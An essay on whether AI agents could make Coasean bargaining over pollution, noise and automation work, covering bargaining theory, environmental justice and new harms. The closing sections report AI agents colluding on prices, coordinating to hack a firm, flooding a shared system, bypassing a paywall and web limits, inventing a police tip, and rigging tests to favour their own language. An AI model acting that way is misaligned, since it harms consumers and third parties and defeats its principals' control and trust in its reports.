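| Firms in the coalition | Share of jobs that members automate | Excess, in percentage points | Gain to a member | Gain to an outsider |
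|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 30 | – | 1.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 20 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 15 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 40% | 5 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| All 7 | 35% | 0 | 6.1 | – |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why all the firms won't join:

- Each firm gains by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do.
- Every firm harms all the others, but each one's share of the harm is too small to justify a separate negotiation.
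- Rivals can't see how much a firm automates, so they can't write a contract about it.
- Automation is expensive to reverse, so punishing a firm afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

AI agents would largely remove the second obstacle, and a binding contract would remove the first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the dilemma persists even when negotiation is costless, which is true if no court enforces the firms' promises. With enforceable contracts, the difficulty is getting firms to sign. In the table, a firm that leaves the full coalition raises its gain from 6.1 to 9.1 if the other six carry on without it. A contract that binds nobody until all seven have signed would solve this, because each firm would then choose between a gain of 6.1 and one of 1.6. The third obstacle is more serious, though the firms could let an outside auditor inspect their payrolls. Competition authorities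 might also object to rivals agreeing to hold back a cheaper technology.

The model covers one industry and one period, with identical firms. In its basic version, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the gap usually shrinks but remains. It disappears if laid-off workers recover their full income, and firms automate too little if those workers find better-paid jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe that including more industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers would buy less from all of them. But owners would also spend or invest their savings in some of those industries, which could offset part of the loss. The model also measures incomes in money, so it leaves out the benefit of lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the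 model shows how excessive automation could arise, not that it is happening.

### Costs and offers that come before the deal

Even when negotiation is nearly free, one party may expect to gain less from a deal than it would cost to prepare for the talks. Suppose the factory and the resident could share a surplus of 40, but she is a poor bargainer and expects to get only 3. Preparing would cost her 5 in time and the factory 10. The total of 15 is well below the surplus, but she would lose 2 by preparing, so they make no deal. Anderlini and Felli (1997), in *Costly Coasian Contracts*, show that this can happen whenever both parties must pay such costs before they negotiate. The factory could offer to cover her 5, but if she must also spend time preparing to negotiate that offer, the same problem arises. In their model, further rounds of agreements don't solve it.

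A deal can still fail if one person's share of the gain is worth less than the effort of taking part. Even with a free agent, a fee of 5p for letting a truck through may not be worth the time a household spends instructing it. In Anderlini and Felli's basic model, however, the parties make every worthwhile deal if one of them can pay for all the preparation alone. A truck company could prepare a standard offer that a household accepts with one tap, although the company would then be writing the terms.

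The second problem arises even if preparation costs nothing. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published in 2005), Jackson and Wilkie study people who can make binding offers to pay each other for particular actions. One of their examples fits two workshops that share a courtyard. Each can install a filter for 5. The first filter is worth 4 to each workshop, and a second is worth another 3 to each. If both install one, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 4. Without payments, neither installs a filter.

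Suppose each workshop offers the other 2 for installing a filter. Both then install one, and together they gain 4, the most they can. But the first workshop can do better by instead promising to pay the second slightly more than 1 for every filter that either of them installs. This makes installing its own filter not worthwhile, and the second workshop knows that. The payment makes it just worthwhile for the second workshop to install a filter alone. The first workshop then gains almost 3 and the second almost nothing, so together they gain only 3. The second workshop could use the same trick. Jackson and Wilkie show that no stable set of offers leads reliably to both filters, even though both sides know all the numbers and contracts cost nothing.

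AI agents could find such offers more easily than people do. But the problem doesn't affect every dispute. Jackson and Wilkie find that binding offers can lead to the efficient outcome when only one side causes harm, as with the factory and the resident. Disputes in which both sides act are riskier, but a neutral third party that holds deposits or a contract that forbids further side offers can help. An agent marketplace could include that ban in its standard terms.

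### What a tax or a rule would need

If bargaining fails, a government may do better, but it needs information too.

| Obstacle to a deal | What a government can do | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace an illness to one factory | Tax every tonne of emissions | Average harm per tonne |
| Rivals can't see how much a firm automates | Require reports and audit them | How much income laid-off workers will recover |
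| A company can't pay for an accident | Require insurance or safety equipment | How likely and how severe an accident is |
| The people harmed aren't born yet | Limit the waste or the emissions | How much to spend now on preventing later harm |

Unlike a tax, a rule such as a compulsory filter also requires some idea of what it will cost each factory. But an inspector may find it easier to check for a filter than to measure every tonne of pollution.

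The automation example shows the damage a wrong tax rate can do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is 30 per automated job with the numbers above. The firms would then automate 35% of their jobs. The loss in joint profits grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the right one, so a tax of 15, half the right amount, would still remove three quarters of the loss. But a tax of 60 would do as much damage as no tax, because the firms would automate only 5%. And if laid-off workers recovered their full income, the right tax would be zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that setting the rate requires only figures for the whole industry, but nobody can observe in advance how well workers will do after a new kind of layoff.

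A tax authority has powers that a bargainer lacks. It can demand payroll records from a firm that doesn't want to make a deal, and it can act for millions of people without asking each of them to name a price. But Acemoglu's argument applies to taxes and rules as much as to deals, since officials may misuse these powers by choosing a policy that suits them or their supporters.

Governments can also limit the total harm and let polluters bargain over who makes the cuts. Under the American programme for sulphur dioxide from power stations, which began in 1995, the government capped total emissions and let the companies trade permits. The millions of people who breathed the air didn't have to negotiate, and the government didn't have to work out which power station could cut its emissions most cheaply. The companies were few enough to identify, and meters recorded what came out of their chimneys.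 AI agents could extend permit trading to smaller polluters, such as workshops and delivery trucks, for which it has been too much trouble.

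## Who gains and who loses when agents trade rights?

A deal can be efficient and still leave one side with almost nothing. When a resident bargains with a factory, her share depends on whether she holds the default right, how rich she is, how long she can wait, and how good and loyal her agent is. An AI agent can improve her representation but does much less to change the other three factors.

### Owners, tenants and the default right

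Krier calls the choice of default right "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". The existing rights he would start from mostly belong to property owners. In his example of the ugly building, tenants on the same street would see it too, but unlike the homeowners, they would have no right they could sell.

Suppose a truck company pays £5 a week for each house its trucks pass, one of which is rented. If the right to clean air belongs to the landlord, the landlord collects the £5 even though the tenant breathes the fumes. If it belongs to whoever lives in the house, the tenant collects the money. Rents would eventually adjust under either rule, because tenants will pay less for a house on a smoky street and more for one that comes with a weekly payment. The choice of rule therefore matters most to the people who live there when the trucks first arrive.

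### The same asthma, a smaller bid

Suppose a workshop gains £30 a week from running a diesel generator, and the fumes drift into the house next door, where a child has asthma. A rich family in that house would pay up to £50 a week to stop the generator. A poor family whose child is equally ill has only £10 a week left after rent and food, so it can't offer more. If the workshop has the right to run the generator, the rich family can pay it to stop, but the poor family can't offer enough and has to live with the fumes.

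If the poor family holds the right, it doesn't have to pay anything. It might then refuse any offer below £40, and the generator would stop.

| Family | Most it would pay to stop the generator | Least it would take to allow it | If the workshop holds the right | If the family holds the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | £50 | £55 | off | off |
| Poor | £10 | £40 | on | off |

All four outcomes are efficient. The generator stays off next to the rich family whatever the law is, but next to the poor family the law determines whether it runs. The gap between £10 and £40 comes from a tight budget, and any endowment effect would widen it. A better agent wouldn't help, because £10 accurately reflects what the family can pay. A tax office could charge the workshop £45 a week for worsening any child's asthma, which would stop the generator next to both houses.

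Holding the right doesn't guarantee clean air either. If the poor family falls behind on the rent, it may accept £20 a week, which the workshop will gladly pay. A sale that both sides want and that harms nobody else is efficient by definition, though Krier doubts that his poor farmer's sale of pollution rights is. The objection is really to the farmer's poverty, and forbidding the sale would leave him with clean air but no cash. The family's sale is harder to defend, because the parents are paid for fumes that their child breathes.

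Housing markets can produce a similar pattern without any negotiation over pollution. Legal Planet's *What Do We Know About Environmental Justice?* (2019) discusses the possibility that poor people are sorting themselves efficiently into polluted places, given the unequal resources they start with. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2018), in *Environmental Justice*, argue that identifying the injustice in such patterns, or predicting a remedy's effects, requires understanding the economics behind them. For example, if poor tenants moved near a plant because homes there were cheap, cleaning up the plant would raise rents and might force some of them out.

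### Who gets the better gas lease

Gas drilling gives more direct evidence, because a company that wants to drill has to negotiate a lease with each owner of the gas under the land. The owner can ask for money and protective clauses, such as a ban on using the surface. This is close to what Krier has in mind, since a private person with a clear right bargains with a company over a nuisance.

Timmins and Vissing (2022), in *Environmental Justice and Coasian Bargaining*, found that wealth affected the lease terms owners obtained, as one would expect if richer people are willing to pay more for a pleasant environment. But race, ethnicity and language still mattered after they accounted for income, house size and acreage. They interpret this as a breakdown of efficient bargaining. Wichman and Cunningham (2017) summarise related research from Tarrant County, Texas, which found that Black and Hispanic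 owners received worse leases and that owners who spoke poor English got fewer protective clauses. Vissing (2015), in *Private Contracts as Regulation*, had also linked worse leases to areas with more minority households.

Timmins and Vissing found a higher risk of later drilling violations where owners had failed to negotiate protective clauses, and local ordinances didn't make up for the missing protections.

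In leases on Pennsylvania's Marcellus Shale, companies tended to concede higher payments and protective clauses together, according to *Negotiations of Oil and Gas Auxiliary Lease Clauses*. This suggests that owners were not simply giving up protection in return for more money. The concessions also had little to do with how productive the wells were. Some owners, such as those with high incomes or from well-organised communities, seem to have had the skill or resources to get better terms on everything.

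These findings support Krier's argument more than they may appear to. A family that speaks little English minds drilling noise as much as its neighbours do. An AI agent that can read a lease in English, explain it in Spanish and ask for the clauses that other owners received should close much of the gap in lease terms, though not the part that comes from wealth.

### Who can afford to wait

Patience can matter as much as skill in bargaining. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational people would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers and each lost something by waiting. Suppose one of them makes an offer each month. Let d1 be what £1 next month is worth today to the person who makes the first offer, and d2 what it is worth to the person who responds.

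The responder will accept any offer that is worth as much to her as waiting a month and making her own. If she could then claim a share y, the proposer has to leave her d2 × y now, so he keeps x = 1 − d2 × y. The same reasoning applies when it is her turn, so y = 1 − d1 × x. Putting the two together gives the proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Suppose the factory makes the first offer and values £1 received next month at 95p today. The resident is behind on her rent and borrows at 25% a month, so she values it at 80p. The factory's share of the surplus is 0.20/0.24, or about 83%, so if the surplus is 40, the factory gets about 33 and she gets about 7. If she makes the first offer, she gets only about 8. Valuing next month's £1 at 95p implies borrowing at about 5% a month, and a large company can borrow at a much lower rate. If the factory valued it at 99p and made the first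 offer, its share would be about 96%.

AI agents could cut the time between offers from a month to a second. Making the first offer would then bring almost no advantage, but the factory would still take about 81%, because the resident would still lose far more from a month's delay than the factory would. In the model they agree at once, and the resident accepts a poor deal because both sides know she can't hold out for a better one.

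Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. This helps people who know their plans well in advance. A tenant with an eviction notice has to find a home this month, even if her agent could keep negotiating for longer. Her agent could keep the deadline secret, unless the landlord's agent finds the eviction case in public court records.

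A cheap loan might help the resident more than a cleverer agent would. If she could borrow on terms that made her as patient as the factory in the first example, she would get 49% of the surplus instead of 17%, even if the factory still made the first offer.

An alternative offer also helps a party, but only if it beats what the talks would bring anyway. The resident who expects 7 gains nothing from a rival company that offers her 5 above her harm. If the rival offers 15, the factory has to match it. Agents could find such rivals for her, but they could also help a company ask twenty towns in one afternoon how little they would accept to take its waste, and the lowest bid would often come from a town that badly needs the money.

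### The buyout of Cheshire

Cheshire, Ohio, was a village of 221 people beside the coal-burning Gavin power plant. In 2001 new pollution controls at the plant sometimes sent a blue haze of sulphuric acid over the village. Residents complained of burning eyes and sores on their lips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company*. The plant's owner, American Electric Power, denied that the emissions were harmful. Residents hired lawyers, who proposed that the company buy their homes. American Electric Power (2002) announced in April 2002 that it would pay $20 million for about 200 parcels of land, roughly $100,000 each. In return, residents gave up the right to sue over any later illness.

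Many residents thought this was a good deal. In the Herald-Standard's *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue*, a retired plant worker called the money "more than fair". The Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind* reported that the company was offering more than the village was worth. But a house next to a coal plant is cheap partly because of the plant, so a price above its market value may still not cover the harm. And nobody could say what the right to sue was worth, because any illness would come later.

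Because the residents could threaten to sue, they didn't have to accept whatever American Electric Power offered. People who lived just outside the village got no offer, according to the Herald-Standard, and the deal turned neighbours against one another. The buyout moved people away from the plant without reducing its emissions, so acid haze could still drift beyond the village. The company planned to house some of its employees temporarily in the empty homes.

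About a dozen people refused to sell, and the company let them stay. Unlike a developer who needs every plot, it could go ahead without theirs. Others found it painful to sell. The Environment Report's *Power Company Buys Polluted Village* describes a man who sold the riverside house where he had planned to retire and his bait shop next door.

The village of Cheshire kept its legal status, although a newspaper quoted in Buckley (2010), *When the lights go out in Cheshire*, believed it was the first entire town that a company had dissolved. Two years later, *Attempt to revive ghost town fails* in The Vindicator reported that a vote to disband the village had failed, and so had an attempt to add 170 people by extending its borders. The organisers of the extension had signatures from 58 landowners, which was a majority of the 85 they counted in the area but not of the 121 the county counted.

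Deryugina and colleagues found it unclear whether real bargains over pollution were the best available or only better than what came before, and the same is unclear for the Cheshire deal. AI agents could have brought people outside the village into the talks with little effort. They could also have proposed different terms for different households, such as selling the house but keeping the right to sue. The company might have refused that option, because protection from lawsuits was part of what it was buying.

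### Whose side is the agent on?

In Project Deal, stronger AI agents got better prices, and people with weaker agents hardly noticed the disadvantage. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in the later book-trading experiment, telling agents to be ruthless improved their results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to a more powerful one improved them by about six times as much.

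Shahidi and colleagues observe that software costs almost nothing to copy, so even good agents could be cheap. But if an agent negotiates better with more computing power, its price may rise with the stakes. Suppose £1,000 of extra computing would raise one side's share of a £1 million surplus by one percentage point, or £10,000. The factory would buy it, but one of 10,000 residents would not buy it alone, because she would gain only £1. Together, the residents could buy it for 10p each. Residents who bargain as a coalition would therefore get better agents as well as more leverage.

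A free agent may cost its user more in the end. Shahidi and colleagues expect some to come with advertising and others to come from the platform that hosts the deal. They compare the trade-offs for the consumer:

| | Agent the user brings | Agent the platform provides |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | closer to the user's wishes, more private, works across platforms | little effort, access to the platform's own data and tools |
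| Drawbacks | setup and running costs, and the platform may restrict its access | may steer the user, is hard to inspect and hard to take elsewhere |

A truck company might offer every household on its routes a free AI agent to collect clean air fees. The agent would come with the truck timetable and need no setup. But it could also save the company money without lying, by suggesting a low starting price or failing to mention that the next street gets twice as much.

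In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild says that today's company chatbots serve the business, not the consumer they supposedly represent. He expects people to move to agents they control, which would deal directly with businesses' agents. But he warns that platforms can keep a disproportionate share of the gains if they stop outside agents from communicating freely.

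Krier trusts competition to get rid of disloyal agents, because users can switch very easily. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison, quoted at length in Cowen's *The economics of agents* (2026), also suspects that siding with the consumer will be the winning strategy, though he admits that much of his optimism depends on it. Competition should work well for shopping agents, since anyone can look up what others paid for the same kettle, but it will work less well for agents that negotiate consent to fumes, because there is no such price to compare.

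Cheaper contracts have already favoured landlords over tenants in Philadelphia. Two professors studied 170,000 leases there from 2005 to 2019. Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021) reports that the leases became much more favourable to landlords and were highly likely to contain unenforceable terms. A major reason was that landlords had adopted shared forms, written by landlord associations and later available online for a small fee. According to Penn Today's *Philadelphia tenants face increasingly hostile legal terrain*, these forms generally contained worse rules for tenants than the leases they replaced. Landlords could draft leases for less, but tenants still had to read them without a lawyer.

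### People who have no agent now

The same example supports the case for cheap agents. A tenant's agent could find an unenforceable clause in seconds, and most tenants can't afford a lawyer to do it. Rothschild complains that researchers often compare AI agents with an all-knowing ideal, when they should compare them with the people and systems the agents would replace. Without an agent, most people in a dispute over noise or fumes would have no representation.

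People with unequal agents can all gain even as the gap between them grows. Suppose a resident has the right to refuse a factory's fumes but can't find or negotiate with its owner, so they never make a deal. If she then gets a mediocre agent and the factory gets an excellent one, she might receive 5 of a surplus of 40. She would gain less than the factory but still be better off than before. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) reports a similar view from Michelle Vaccaro, the Harvard researcher behind the negotiation competition at MIT. She thinks capable models could give expert help to people who could never afford it, but could also entrench existing advantages if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

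The optimistic view is most convincing when the poor person has something to sell. The company needs the signature of the owner of gas rights in Texas, and a better agent can get that owner a higher price. But if the factory is allowed to emit fumes, the resident's agent can only help her pay it to stop, and a family with £10 a week to spare can't offer much. Easier bargaining might even leave her worse off, because a company that now leaves her street alone could use its own agent to find out that her landlord will sell consent cheaply.

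### Publicly funded agents

Krier compares the publicly funded agents he proposes to public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He also suggests vouchers, like Sweden's school vouchers, so people could choose their own provider. He would be generous with credits for voting, healthcare and education, but not for disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. A fee for diesel fumes could belong in either group. Alternatively, everyone could receive the same allowance of computing power to spend as they like, so officials wouldn't have to decide which disputes matter.

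A public AI agent would avoid the heavy caseloads of many human public defenders, because another copy can take each new case. But if the council wants to build an incinerator, residents may not trust an agent that the council supplies, and a voucher would let them hire a different one. The voucher's value would have to rise with the stakes, because an amount that pays for a good agent in a dispute over trucks may be far too small when a factory is spending heavily on a twenty-year deal.

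A voucher also does nothing about differences in wealth. In the generator example, the poor family would still bid £10 even with the best agent available. An extra £5 a week in cash would raise its bid to £15 at most, which is half of what the workshop gains. Giving the family the right to refuse the fumes would stop the generator, or at least bring the family some money.

### Votes and points in place of money

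Krier's equal votes would remove the rich family's advantage over the poor one but, like the ballots on data centres, would not measure how much each household cares. If five of the forty households on a street have asthmatic children and want trucks kept out, and the other 35 want faster deliveries, the majority will vote to allow the trucks whether the five are rich or poor.

A city could instead give every household 100 points a year to spend on decisions about its street. A family with an asthmatic child could put all its points into keeping trucks out, while others spent theirs on parking or noise. If nobody could buy more points, rich and poor families could express the same need equally strongly. This resembles the equal allowance of "agent wealth" that Krier mentions.

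However, poor families might want to sell their points. If the city allowed sales, the rich would soon hold most of the points. If it banned sales, a family that cares more about its rent than about trucks would lose an option it wanted. Points also can't compensate a truck company for taking a longer route. They would work best for dividing something that a group already controls, such as the hours when a street is open to traffic.

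### Loyalty and negotiation norms

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate. According to 凤凰网 and Colliander's accounts of the report, people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. It was working on norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of another agent without becoming paranoid. It had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment.

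A signed mandate could define what an agent's loyalty means in a particular case. One resident might tell her agent to get the highest price, while another might tell hers to accept less to stay on good terms with a neighbour.

Norms that apply to every agent can shift a lot of money. If all agents split every surplus equally, the impatient resident would get 20 of the 40 instead of 7. That might be a good rule, but the AI company would be redistributing money from its business customers to the people they bargain with. Factories would have reason to switch to a provider whose agents bargain harder, so the norm would probably work only if all the large providers agreed to it or a law required it. A company whose model represents both sides also has a conflict of interest, which lawyers generally avoid by declining to act for one side.

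Rules for human agents offer some precedents. Colliander reports that the researchers who ran the book-trading experiment compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with advisers who must pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggested that AI agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run before a household lets its agent sell anything. The family could rank ten offers, such as £5 a week for trucks until 8 p.m. or £12 for trucks all night, and see whether the agent ranks them the same way. A duty to get the best price is harder to apply to fumes, because they have no market price. But a regulator could rerun a sample of finished negotiations with other agents and publish how much more or less each provider's customers would have received, so that households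 could check the results before choosing an agent. Anthropic made much the same comparison when it ran Project Deal with two models.

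## What new harms could bargaining agents cause?

Even a loyal and capable agent can do harm, because whatever makes it easier to reach a good deal also makes it easier to threaten someone or form a cartel. People practised extortion and price-fixing long before AI, and AI agents have already fixed prices in experiments. Researchers can still only predict how often either would happen in a market for fumes or noise.

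### Paying people to stop

Suppose a firm has the right to emit fumes and buys a burner that produces nothing and costs 10 a year to run. The fumes would harm the resident next door by 60 a year. Switching the burner off therefore saves the two of them 70 a year compared with making no deal. If they split that evenly, she pays the firm 25 a year. The air is clean and no further deal could help both, so the outcome counts as efficient. But she is paying to avoid fumes that the firm had no reason to emit except to get her money, and the money it spent on the burner bought nothing useful.

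Kelly's *Strategic Spillovers* describes how some Chicagoans in the nineteenth century bought vacant lots in residential areas, threatened to build stables, and made the neighbours buy them out at a steep price. They could do this because courts decided whether a stable was a nuisance only after it had opened. The paper also cites a San Francisco newspaper's report that a speculator had bought a lot in a respectable district for a brothel, knowing that the residents would pay him to leave.

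The resident could refuse to pay and expect the firm to turn the burner off, since running it without payment would only lose the firm money. But a firm with many neighbours might run it anyway so that the others take its threats seriously. One prediction is that a firm could also use an AI agent that can prove its instructions are to keep the burner on until she pays.

Coase acknowledged that people might threaten harm to improve their bargaining position, and economists argued about the problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Medema (2015), in *A magnificent business prospect*, uses that debate to show that the Coase theorem's meaning depended on how each economist modelled it. In the burner example, nobody would waste money on a burner if the resident could make a deal before the firm bought it. But she can't bargain in advance with everyone who might buy one.

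The best-documented modern case involves HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let plants in developing countries destroy their HFC-23 and sell carbon credits to polluters in rich countries. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits. Kelly puts the value of those credits at $300,000, and the cost of making and destroying the gas at $5,000. A plant that produced three tonnes of HFC-23 with every hundred tonnes of refrigerant could earn about $9,000 in credits per tonne of refrigerant, on top of the refrigerant's sale price.

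*Perverse incentives under the CDM* reports that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. In 2010 the United Nations stopped issuing credits to five Chinese projects and began an investigation.

The scheme capped each plant's yearly credits at a baseline, which officials calculated from the plant's output and waste rate in the years up to 2004. But the United Nations had announced the programme in 2003, so managers had time to raise their baselines, and Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that they did.

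The damage to the climate may still have been small. The baselines stayed fixed while the refrigerant business grew, so plants also destroyed a lot of gas without receiving credits for it. Munnings and colleagues estimate that, for twelve projects in China and Mexico, these uncredited reductions nearly cancelled out the undeserved credits. Their estimate depends on forecasts of how much gas the plants would otherwise have produced. Plants in Russia, under a related scheme with different rules, raised their output of waste gas to record levels once they could earn credits from it.

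Buyers of the credits still paid far more than it cost to destroy the gas. In *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated*, the campaign group EIA put the bill at almost a billion euros a year and wanted manufacturers to destroy the gas at their own expense. That would have changed the default right, because a plant that isn't allowed to release the gas can't charge anyone for destroying it.

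Any deal that pays people to do less of something needs a baseline. In Krier's example, a health insurer offers a customer a lower premium for buying less sugar. The customer could buy extra sugar for a month before the offer starts to raise his baseline, and an agent told to get him the lowest premium might suggest this.

The default right and liability rules can prevent much of this. If the resident has the right to clean air, she can have the burner switched off without paying. If the firm may emit but must compensate her, running the burner costs it 70 a year, and she can ignore the threat. Liability also works without anyone having to judge the firm's motives. Kelly points out that it is hard to tell whether a business operates despite the harm it causes or because of it, and a ban on every troublesome business would also stop useful ones. Under liability, a factory that gains 100 from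 its process can pay the 60 in compensation and keep operating.

Giving the right to the victims creates a smaller opportunity of the same kind. Somebody could rent a cheap room beside the factory just to sell his consent. A cut-off date would help by preventing people who move in after a project is announced from charging for their consent. The CDM used a similar rule to keep newly built plants from earning credits.

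### Agreeing at someone else's expense

The owner of Krier's delivery truck benefits when streets compete. Suppose the households on each of several streets would accept as little as £2 in total to let the truck through, and taking the main road would cost its owner an extra £3. If the streets compete, the fee should fall towards £2. If their agents agree to charge £2.90, the truck still comes through, but its owner pays 90p more. Another truck, whose owner would spend only £2.50 extra on the main road, now goes that way, and the 50p difference between that expense and the £2 the households would have accepted is lost.

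The coalition of 10,000 residents relies on the same ability to agree on a price. Competition law would have to let people who breathe the same fumes bargain together while stopping residents of rival streets from fixing their fees. This rule could be hard to apply to corner residents, who may belong to both groups.

AI agents readily fix prices in experiments. In August 2026 Anthropic described a game in which three to eight agents sold goods to the same customers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was meant to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

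In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what makes collusion between AI agents break down. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly without knowing how demand worked. "Patient" agents were told to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
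| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A town with dozens of competing streets might therefore be fairly safe, but two streets on either side of a warehouse would not be. Using models of different sizes hardly helped, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program brought the price to within 2–8% of the competitive level.

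How a company sets up its agents can also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high if they chose a new price every round after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. An inspector who checks only the model and its instructions could miss this difference in setup.

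These results suggest a risk in having a city publish what residents of similar streets accept, because rival streets could also use the figures to match prices. If the city instead published averages a few months late, they would still help a family judge an offer, but would make it harder for streets to notice and punish a neighbouring street that lowers its fee.

Collusion is also harder to prosecute when agents don't communicate, since competition law mostly targets agreements. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that regulators already worry about pricing systems that keep prices high without direct communication. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that harm consumers by exploiting the biases of AI shopping agents.

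Two sides of a deal can also agree to harm a third party. For example, a factory could pay nearby residents for permission to run when the wind blows towards the next town. Both sides would gain, and their agents could find the arrangement in seconds by reading weather forecasts. A pollution monitor in the next town would reveal it, but somebody outside the deal would have to install one.

Agents have also coordinated against outsiders in settings other than pricing games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. It concludes that individually safe agents may be unsafe in a group, so testing a household's agent on its own would miss part of the risk.

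### When asking is free

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often, but together they made the system nearly useless.

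Employers already face a milder version of this with AI-written job applications, which do more than add to their reading. Shahidi and colleagues point out that part of an application's value is as a signal. Employers could once take a tailored letter as evidence that an applicant cared enough about the job to spend an evening on it, but they can't when writing one takes no effort.

AI makes it easier to block projects as well as to make deals. Homeowners in Britain can already buy AI-written objections to planning applications. Suppose a new building would cost a household £100, and an objection has a one in ten chance of stopping it. Objecting is then worth £10 to the household, which wouldn't give up an evening it values at £40 to write the letter but would pay an agent 50p to do it. If 1,000 households do the same and a planning officer spends ten minutes on each letter, the council has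 another 167 hours of work.

Some of those letters will come from people who had a good case but no time to write. The council could use AI to group the letters by argument and read each argument once. It would then lose a rough measure of how much people care, because the number of letters would no longer reflect how much time people spent writing them.

Cheap objections could also revive the Chicago stable trick. Kelly mentions "objector blackmail", in which people object to a legal settlement so that the parties will pay them to withdraw. Someone could similarly object to 10,000 building plans in towns he has never visited. If one developer in a hundred paid him £250 to withdraw, he would collect £25,000. The objections would cost him £400,000 at £40 each, but only £5,000 at 50p each. Courts could refuse to enforce payments for withdrawing objections, but that would also prevent a developer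 from compensating a neighbour who really would lose her light. A better rule would let only people who live or work near the site sell their consent.

The usual remedy for flooding is a small fee. At a penny a request, an agent that asks 30 times a second costs its owner £18 a minute, which should quickly lead the owner to change its settings. But the same fee could prevent Krier's truck deal. If the detour costs £3, the surplus is only £1, and exchanging three messages with each of the forty households would cost £1.20. Charging once per street would avoid this, provided the households have already agreed on a joint price. For planning objections, the council could refund the fee to anyone who raises a relevant point, so that poor families don't have to pay to be heard.

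### Agents that go too far

A fee works only if agents pay it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which draws on reports in Axios and the *Guardian*, describes how Claude got around a fee on a Georgia state website and retrieved vote counts without anyone asking it to. Claude was collecting public data for an internal Anthropic statistics project. Anthropic said that it had not accessed individual voter records.

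Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other actions of this sort on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms and got around limits on its web access. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the tip was invented. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

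None of these agents was negotiating for a household, but agents that do could easily behave the same way. A truck's agent told to keep costs down might find that an old version of a street's booking page still issues free passes, and use it. The residents would lose their fee, and the truck's owner might never find out why deliveries had become cheaper. The owner should be liable for the unpaid fee, because otherwise he has little reason to check how his agent saves money.

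An agent can also give away something its principal never offered. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents that had to convert one program into different languages, some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Similarly, two neighbours' agents might settle a dispute over night-time noise by giving up one neighbour's right to quiet without her consent. An agent therefore needs a list of things it may not trade, in addition to prices for everything else.

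The other side may lie to an agent or trick it, as one entrant tried in the MIT negotiation competition. Anthropic tested how well its models cope with lies by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was unreliable. Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy even when the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A resident's agent may have a harder task, because the factory may be the only source for what a filter costs.

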